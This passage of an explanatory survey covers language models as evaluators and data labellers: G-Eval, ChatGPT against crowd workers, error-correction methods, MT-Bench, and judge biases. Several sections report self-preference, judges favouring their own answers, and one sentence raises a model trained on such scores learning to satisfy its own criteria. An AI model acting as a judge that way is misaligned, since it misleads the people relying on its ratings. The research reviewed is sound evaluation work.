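| G-Eval with GPT-4, without probability weighting | 0.502 |
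| G-Eval with GPT-4, complete | 0.514 |

Most of G-Eval's success came from GPT-4. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised G-Eval's average by 0.113, whereas the definitions, steps and other detail added 0.035 over a bare request, which already matched UniEval. Probability weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, raising GPT-3.5's average from 0.346 to 0.401.

Weighting seemed to make GPT-4 worse as measured by Kendall's tau, lowering the average from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which their calculation counts neither for nor against an evaluator. An evaluator that gives two similar summaries the same whole number therefore doesn't risk ordering them wrongly.

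G-Eval led UniEval by more on dialogue, 0.588 to 0.417, and did as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4. On a test of whether summaries agree with their sources, G-Eval averaged 0.611 with GPT-4 but only 0.461 with GPT-3.5, while UniEval averaged 0.575.

Liu and colleagues also warned that G-Eval might be biased towards text written by language models. They used it to score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which human judges had already compared. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score, even among the pairs where the human judges preferred the writer's. The differences were under a quarter of a point, and the human judges barely agreed with each other (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so this was weak evidence of what researchers now call self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. They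 worried that a model trained with such scores as its reward would learn to satisfy its own criteria instead of the reader's.

### Evidence against replacing human raters

In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) accepted that prompted models beat the usual metrics overall, but asked whether the models treat all systems alike. They used the SummEval ratings of 12 systems that write summaries in their own words. In separate prompts, they asked ChatGPT to give a one-sentence reason and then a score, to choose among five described ratings, and to compare two summaries directly.

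When ChatGPT gave a reason before its score, it had a higher Spearman correlation with the experts than any version of BARTScore on consistency and relevance, but not on coherence or fluency. It also had trouble telling apart systems of similar quality, which developers most often need to compare.

The main test was whether ChatGPT's accuracy depended on how good a system was. For each system $i$, Shen and colleagues took the average human score $Q_i$ and the correlation $P_i$ between ChatGPT's scores and the human scores for that system's 100 summaries. They then correlated the two lists:

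$$M = \rho([Q_1,\dots,Q_k],\,[P_1,\dots,P_k])$$

An evaluator that works equally well on good and bad systems has an $M$ near zero. Shen and colleagues found that correlation with human ratings fell as the systems improved, which makes $M$ negative. Some of this decline could occur with any evaluator, because when nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a 4 or a 5, the scores vary little and small disagreements lower the correlation a lot. Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem because systems keep improving and the evaluator is least informative about the best ones.

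Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and concluded that it, too, beat the usual metrics but was not ready to replace human raters. Another difficulty is rating each quality separately. In the study by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT's fluency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.96, so they were hardly separate measurements. Defining the two qualities in the prompt reduced the correlation to 0.84.

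Shen and colleagues recommended scoring the same summaries with both of their rating prompts and using human evaluators if the two sets of scores disagreed. Agreement between the prompts is only a rough check, since one model can make the same mistake under both. The models they tested are out of date, but their argument for checking an evaluator separately on strong and weak systems does not depend on which model is used.

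### Reading a score from the wrong place

Weighting by probability has a weakness that went largely unnoticed in 2023. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the permitted ratings, however small they are. If the ratings 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.000002, 0.000005 and 0.000003, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the score is again 4.1, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

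In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in G-Eval's own prompt. The form ends with "Coherence:" and no space, so a model will normally write a space before the digit. They ran the prompts for all four SummEval qualities on seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A rating was not the most probable next token in any of the 44,800 cases. On one model, Qwen3-4B, the five ratings together typically had a probability of about 0.001%.

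One fix is to look for a space followed by a digit. This raised the combined probability on Qwen3-4B to 99%, but all seven models treat the space as a separate token, so the five ratings begin with the same token and every summary gets the same score. Guo and colleagues therefore scored the space and the digit together. This improved the correlation with human ratings in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and quality and lowered it in the other 9, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.22 to a loss of 0.08. Very improbable tokens can evidently still carry some information about quality.

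This problem does not affect the best-known G-Eval results, those for GPT-4, because Liu and colleagues calculated them by counting ratings that the model actually wrote. Their GPT-3.5 results did use token probabilities. Guo and colleagues did not test that model, but weighting by its probabilities improved the results, which suggests that the probabilities were informative. The most doubtful results come from running G-Eval's prompt on open models and reading the first token. Their errors could be in either direction, so no general correction is possible. Anyone repeating such a study can check the ratings' combined probability before rescaling and read what the model writes when allowed to continue.

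A different failure occurs when the text under evaluation contains a question and the model starts to answer it instead of scoring the text. Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, the most probable next token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions that a reader got right from those the reader got wrong. Beginning the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" made the forecasts somewhat better than chance.

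Written verdicts can fail in the same way. OpenCompass, a software package for testing models, has a grading prompt in which the judge writes A for a correct answer and B for an incorrect one. Guo and colleagues ran it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge on multiple-choice questions. In 500 cases the letter of the right choice matched the letter of the wrong verdict, and the judge gave that verdict 44 times. After they reordered the choices so that the right one was C or D, the judge gave the wrong verdict once.

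## Labelling data in place of crowd workers

Researchers need to label texts by category, for example to find which film reviews are positive or which tweets are about politics. Machine learning researchers use these labels to train and test classifiers. Social scientists count them to compare groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties.

From 2005 the cheap way to get labels in bulk was to hire crowd workers, who do small tasks online for a few cents each. Amazon opened the best-known marketplace, Mechanical Turk, that year. More than 500,000 workers signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman, who worked on the site full time, lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the tasks. Researchers often had trained assistants label a small set of texts carefully and crowd workers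 label a larger number, according to Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023).

### From codebook to prompt

Human labellers work from a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for unclear cases. Gilardi and colleagues wrote one for tweets about content moderation, which is how social media sites decide which posts to remove or flag. A tweet is relevant if it discusses a platform's rules or a government's regulation of them. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter has marked as disputed is irrelevant, because it is moderated content but does not discuss moderation.

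To label data with a language model, a researcher puts the codebook and a text into a prompt and asks for a label. People also label a sample of the texts, and the researcher compares their labels with the model's. If the two sets match closely enough, the model labels the rest. Much of the later dispute is about how closely they must match.

### GPT-3 as a labeller

In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to label training data for smaller models. Each prompt contained a few human-labelled examples, followed by the new text. A GPT-3 label for a film review cost as little as $0.002, compared with $0.11 for a human label at Google's listed prices. A small model trained on $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels did as well as one trained on $27.50 worth of human labels. This was partly because $1.10 bought up to about 480 GPT-3 labels, while $27.50 bought 250 human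 ones. Human labels gave better results when the budget was ample. On a limited budget, mixing the two worked best, for instance by having people relabel the texts for which GPT-3's confidence scores were lowest.

Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, tested a later GPT-3 model. They trained one classifier on 3,000 film reviews labelled by GPT-3 and another on 3,000 labelled by humans. The first classified 87.75% of test reviews correctly, and the second 88.47%. GPT-3's labels cost about $11, and the human labels would have cost an estimated $221 to $300.

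The method failed when the task was to identify which of 64 relations linked two things named in a sentence, such as the relation between a country and its head of government. The prompt had room for only one example of each relation. Classifiers trained on 384 of GPT-3's labels scored below 0.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A classifier trained on 704 human labels scored 34, so the small number of labels does not explain the failure. GPT-3 was more useful when Ding and colleagues had it write sentences that expressed a given relation. A classifier trained on 12,800 of those sentences scored up to 68, compared with 85 for one trained on the same number of human-labelled sentences.

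When Ding and colleagues had GPT-3 label the test reviews directly instead of using the small classifier, 95.77% of its labels were correct. Direct labelling is also simpler for a social scientist with a fixed collection of texts.

### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk

In the spring of 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared how accurately ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles. The workers had good approval records and used the same codebook as ChatGPT, whose prompt included no labelled examples. The tasks included judging relevance, identifying a tweet's position on a US internet law and choosing among 14 ways of framing an issue. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price.

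Gilardi and colleagues took the correct labels from political science students they had trained, and measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed. ChatGPT could not have beaten the students on this measure, because their labels were the standard. Leaving out the texts they disagreed on also removed many of the hardest cases. The result supports replacing crowd workers with ChatGPT, but not replacing trained annotators.

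ChatGPT can also lead by 25 points and still have mediocre accuracy. On relevance, which has only two possible labels, ChatGPT was right on 59% to 83% of texts, depending on the dataset. The lowest figure came from tweets posted in January 2023. ChatGPT misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the prompt had no example.

Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% with less randomness. Two students agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd workers agreed 56% of the time. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's advantage, since a model that marked every tweet relevant would give the same labels 100% of the time, even if many of those labels were wrong.

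### Crowd workers who used ChatGPT

Crowd workers could also use ChatGPT themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 distinct summaries. To identify any written by a model, they trained a detector on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The detector was 99% accurate on held-out human and ChatGPT summaries.

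The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 46%. When Veselovsky and colleagues counted only summaries that the detector rated at least 98% likely to be machine-written, the count fell to 15, or 33%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, together running from 20% to 61%. As a partial check, the workers' keystrokes showed that five summaries involved no pasting, and the detector classified all five as human-written.

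A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another, which is a problem for anyone studying how people write.

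Neither study tested labelling. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT. A worker saves much less time by pasting a tweet into a chatbot to choose between two labels. Gilardi and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with each other 56% of the time, which also makes it unlikely that many of them were copying ChatGPT's answers. Still, researchers could no longer assume that labels bought from crowd workers were made by humans.

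### Uneven results across tasks

Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, found that a model's success on one labelling task was a poor predictor of its success on another. They had research assistants answer two yes-or-no questions about tweets from US news outlets, with 1,000 tweets for each question. The first was whether the tweet was political, and the second was whether it contained an "exemplar", a person a journalist mentions to illustrate a story. GPT-4 did as well as any model on the first question, but with a generic prompt and no examples it found only about 10% of the exemplars.

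The human annotators agreed about equally well on both questions (0.86 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the second was not obviously harder for people. The model may not have used the researchers' broad definition of an uncommon term. Custom prompts and added examples generally helped, but not consistently. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the human labels, was best or joint best on both questions.

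Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues recommend training such a classifier and advise caution with ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI keeps changing its models, so later researchers may be unable to reproduce the labels. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but the reproducibility problem remains for any model that its owner can alter or withdraw.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

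Social scientists usually use labels to make comparisons, and a small number of errors can spoil a comparison. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 20% of the posts in each group are hateful. The model labels the second group perfectly, but in the first it wrongly flags another 5% of the posts as hateful because they contain harmless slang. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but the researcher would find that 25% of the first group's posts are hateful, against 20% of the second's. This false difference is statistically significant by the usual test.

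Errors that fall evenly on both groups have the opposite effect. If the model flips a random 10% of labels, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, and a small study may miss it. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study with 90% accurate labels. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

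Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens with real data. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

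| Source of labels | Finds a difference absent from the human labels | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of figures covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk weights both groups equally. By this measure, the smallest models were hardly better than random labels.

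Part of the 31% reflects the strictness of the test. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from human labels as the truth, and when that result is close to the significance threshold, a few changed labels can flip it. A second team of human annotators would also have flipped some results. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred far from it, and allowing for uncertainty in the human result changed the overall estimates little. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Current models probably do better, because risk fell as models became more capable, but the gains were already shrinking among the largest models tested.

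Researchers can also cheat through their choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. That is perhaps unsurprising with at least 90 combinations to search, but the figure was still 69.7% when the search was restricted to the seven best models. This kind of cheating was harder with older classifiers, because training a new one took human labels and effort. Rewording a prompt creates a new labeller with little effort, and readers of the paper cannot tell how many the researcher tried.

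Using a language model to label data was no safer on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. A model could also pass the alternative annotator test, which checks whether it can stand in for an individual annotator, and still be unsafe to use.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

If people label a random sample of the same texts, a researcher can measure the model's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the method for an average as

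$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels $f$ over the $N$ texts that only the model has labelled. The second is the model's average error on the $n$ texts that also have human labels $Y$.

Suppose the model labels 62% of 10,000 reviews positive. On another 500 reviews, drawn at random from the same source, it labels 60% positive and people label 54% positive. The model overcounts by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. This is higher than the 54% from people alone because the model's labels suggest that the 500 reviews happened to include a slightly smaller share of positive ones than the 10,000.

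The benefit is a narrower margin of error, whose size depends on how much the model's errors vary:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

If the model wrongly marks 8% of reviews positive and 2% negative, the corrected estimate is 56% plus or minus 2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone give 54% plus or minus 4.4 points, and matching the corrected margin would take about 1,150 human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. In this example, the rule gives a saving of 64%, while the actual saving is 56%.

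Survey statisticians have long used the same estimator for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to regressions and other quantities, without assuming that the model is accurate. A very poor model can make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore uses the data to choose how much weight to give the model's labels, and that weight can fall to zero.

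Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for regressions on labelled documents. It replaces each document's label with

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction based on the model's label, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert has labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing that document for the expert. Most documents have no expert label, so they keep the prediction. If experts label 5% of documents at random, each correction is multiplied by 20, because each labelled document represents 20. A document with a prediction of 0.9 and an expert label of 0 gets 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1. This value is meaningless as a label for one document, but across the whole collection the corrections cancel the model's bias. Researchers can send more of the difficult documents to experts,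 provided they know each document's probability of selection and it is always above zero.

Both methods depend on how researchers use the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until the model's labels fit the 500 human labels will underestimate the model's error on the rest of the data, so they need separate human labels for choosing the prompt.

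In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using human labels alone did better on average than using them to correct for errors in model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a similar correction method greatly reduced false findings, but they missed true differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Some of that increase comes from having accurate margins of error, since the uncorrected mix finds more differences of both kinds, true and false. With 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for the uncorrected mix. Egami and colleagues prove that the intervals from design-based supervised learning are valid in large samples, but this does not ensure that the method detects more true differences than the human labels alone would.

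### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Social scientists now commonly use models to label text, but they less commonly check the labels. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested models as labellers or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validation. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to collect as many expert labels as they can, choose the models and prompts before the analysis, and report every combination they tried.

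According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the prompt is often the most consequential choice. The guide sets out a three-step search (explore, select, evaluate) that guards against overfitting, or choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test sample. Cost is still an issue for large collections. Gilardi and colleagues sent ChatGPT one tweet at a time, repeating the instructions with each. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reuses their data and attributes the waste in its title to this practice. With a 600-word codebook and 30-word tweets, sending 20 tweets together cuts the input from 12,600 words to 1,200.

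Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, according to a notice on the site's *Participation Agreement*. In August it announced that the site would close permanently on 30 September. The announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, cites only an internal assessment, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to language models.

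## Choosing the better of two chatbot answers

Most tests of language models in early 2023 had short, fixed answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions. By then, chatbots were writing travel posts and explaining economics to beginners, and multiple-choice scores were a poor measure of how well they did these tasks.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with no chatbot training, on 3,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3 out of 100, but the average score GPT-4 gave its answers to open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Their explanation is that a few thousand conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people roughly share this preference.

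Existing open-ended test questions had become too easy. People had trouble seeing any difference between the best chatbots' answers to the questions that Stanford researchers had used for Alpaca, another chatbot built on LLaMA.

### Vicuna and "90%" of ChatGPT's quality

In March 2023 a team from Berkeley and four other universities, known as LMSYS, trained LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for around $300. In its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put the resulting chatbot at more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

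GPT-4 wrote 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, the Vicuna team put Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's into one prompt, and GPT-4 scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The team then added up the scores.

| Rival | Rival's points | Vicuna's points | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
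| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The "90%" is therefore a ratio of points, and such ratios make chatbots look closer than they are. LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's points even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. Vicuna's total score also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which chatbot it was compared with, so GPT-4 was not grading on a fixed scale.

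LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. The team then ran the systematic study reported by Zheng and colleagues.

### The MT-Bench procedure

That study introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written by people, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

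A judge can grade the answers in three ways:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and two answers, writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. The prompt lists qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. It also tells the judge to ignore the order, the length and the assistants' names.
- In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer, explains its view and gives a score from 1 to 10.
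- In reference-guided grading, which suits mathematics, the prompt also contains a solution to compare the answers with.

To judge second turns, Zheng and colleagues put both complete conversations into a single prompt. When they split the turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 confused the two chatbots' earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for a plan based on the "second example" in the chatbot's previous reply. GPT-4 used the second example from the other chatbot's reply and marked down the correct answer.

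LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, from June 2023, uses single-answer grading, which needs far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. It lists MT-Bench scores for 28 chatbots, each the average of 160 grades. On this harder test, a newer Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, which is 80% of GPT-3.5's 7.94.

The second turn also widened the gap between chatbots. LMSYS found that the smaller Vicuna-7B's score fell from 6.69 on first turns to 5.30 on second turns, while GPT-4's rose from 8.96 to 9.03.

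### One comparison in both orders

Pairwise comparison needs a safeguard because a judge's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times; otherwise, they recorded a tie.

One of their examples is a question about business etiquette in Japan, with answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B.

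| Answer shown first | GPT-4's choice | GPT-4's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's | GPT-3.5's | More detailed, and covers dress code and language |
| Vicuna's | Vicuna's | More detailed, and covers titles and eye contact |

Each explanation is accurate but incomplete, since each answer contains points that the other lacks. GPT-4 favored whichever answer came first, so the result is a tie under the rule.

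The rule doubles the number of verdicts needed, but a judge that picked winners at random would still choose the same answer twice in half of all comparisons, and the rule would record those as wins. Running each comparison once, with the answers in random order, takes half as many verdicts. Position bias then cancels out over many comparisons, although it may still decide any single verdict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still applies the stricter rule to verdicts from GPT-5.1.

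### Position bias

To measure the problem on deliberately hard choices, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers by running GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 opening questions. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unreadable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
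| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude-v1 was much less consistent than random picking would have been. Part of its bias was towards one of the names the prompt gave the assistants. When Zheng and colleagues changed those names, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it then favoured the second answer more often than the first.

GPT-4's consistency also depended on the format of the verdict. It fell to 51.2% when the prompt asked GPT-4 to score each answer, as in the Vicuna evaluation, and GPT-4 then favoured the first answer in 46.2% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the usual prompt raised consistency to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much and did not bring GPT-4's verdicts closer to human ones.

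The order of the answers matters much less when one is clearly better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but on 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. It was also consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions and 36% of humanities questions.

The best current judges have little position bias on ordinary comparisons. Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. They switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the rates may differ in normal use.

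| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Running a judge again with the answers in the same order does not reveal whether its verdict depends on that order. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts, but its verdicts also changed most often when the answers were swapped.

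Norman and colleagues also report how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. The difference ranges from 0.002 to 0.192, and the higher figures are hard to interpret. If swapping the order of the answers changes 18.9% of verdicts, it can move that share by at most 0.095, so ties probably account for much of Qwen 3 8B's 0.192.

Language-model judges still struggle to choose between near-equal answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of the same length, with no option to call a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. They preferred the second summary when the article came at the end of the prompt, and usually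 the first when it came at the start.

The direction of a judge's position bias can't be assumed. The judges of 2023 leaned towards the first answer, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second. It changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped, choosing the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one.

Allowing ties helps a judge stay consistent when the order of the two answers is swapped. Zarei and colleagues cut disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65% by adding an "Equal" option and having the judge assess each criterion before deciding. Order may be a bigger problem with long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

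Brocai and Becker found position bias mostly in pairs of similar quality, where errors harm a ranking least. They also found that a judge's overall consistency only weakly predicted the quality of its rankings.

### Length bias

Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a judge that prefers them may be right. To test whether judges favor length itself, Zheng and colleagues made answers longer without adding content. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list above the original. An answer about how cells make proteins, for example, now listed transcription and translation twice.

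Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). GPT-3.5 described a padded answer about protein as more detailed and accurate. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding misled them. The test is small, though, and its padding is unusually crude.

In a study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although it was only about 13 words longer on average. They then had the models rewrite each summary until a word counter confirmed that it was close to a tenth of the article's length. This reduced the typical gap to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

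In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in medical answers. They had eight judges rank eight models' answers to 620 questions from doctors. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer, they found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges.

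Unlike the padding test, none of these three studies held content fixed. A longer summary can cover more of the article, and completeness was one of the five criteria for the medical answers, so longer answers probably deserved some of their advantage. The MT-Bench result comes from one prompt and one set of questions, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Longer answers still tend to win in some settings, but these figures do not show how much of that is bias.

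### Wrong answers to mathematics questions

GPT-4 also made mistakes when judging answers to problems it could solve. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295 and declared the second chatbot correct. When given the problem without the two answers, GPT-4 answered $280.

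Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. With the usual prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem itself before judging cut the failures to 6, but GPT-4 still sometimes copied an error from one of the answers. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt and was then shown that solution as a reference. This method can only work on problems the judge can solve.

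A model acting as judge can miss factual errors in the same way. In the paper's opening example, the question is how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Vicuna's answer included the claim that the purchases may raise mortgage rates, although buying bonds normally lowers rates. GPT-4 called the answer relevant and accurate.

Current models are much better than earlier ones at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that the 2024 model GPT-4o matched the correct label on 66.7% of JudgeBench items, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 95.6%.

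### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues could not settle whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. A proper test would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

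A judge may also pick its own bad answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is bad. If it got a question wrong, it is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. They looked at questions where a better answer $o_R$ was available and calculated

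$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own answer over } o_R) - P(\text{judge picks another model's answer over } o_R)$$

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own answer when it was inferior with an average probability of 39.1%. The probability was about 32.3% for other models' inferior answers, so only 6.8 points were self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent bias to judges' uncertainty. The remaining self-preference tended to be larger in bigger models, reaching 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. Most of the judges they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

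Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. The difference disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that each gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time, and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

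Labels alone affected the scores. A selection described as "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and one described as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of its actual source.

Ansari and colleagues found a much larger effect when current models judged full answers with no names attached. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 0.97 places for Claude Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7.

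The method slightly exaggerates the effect, because every judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven answers down. If all the judges did this equally, the real shift would be about 1.07 places.

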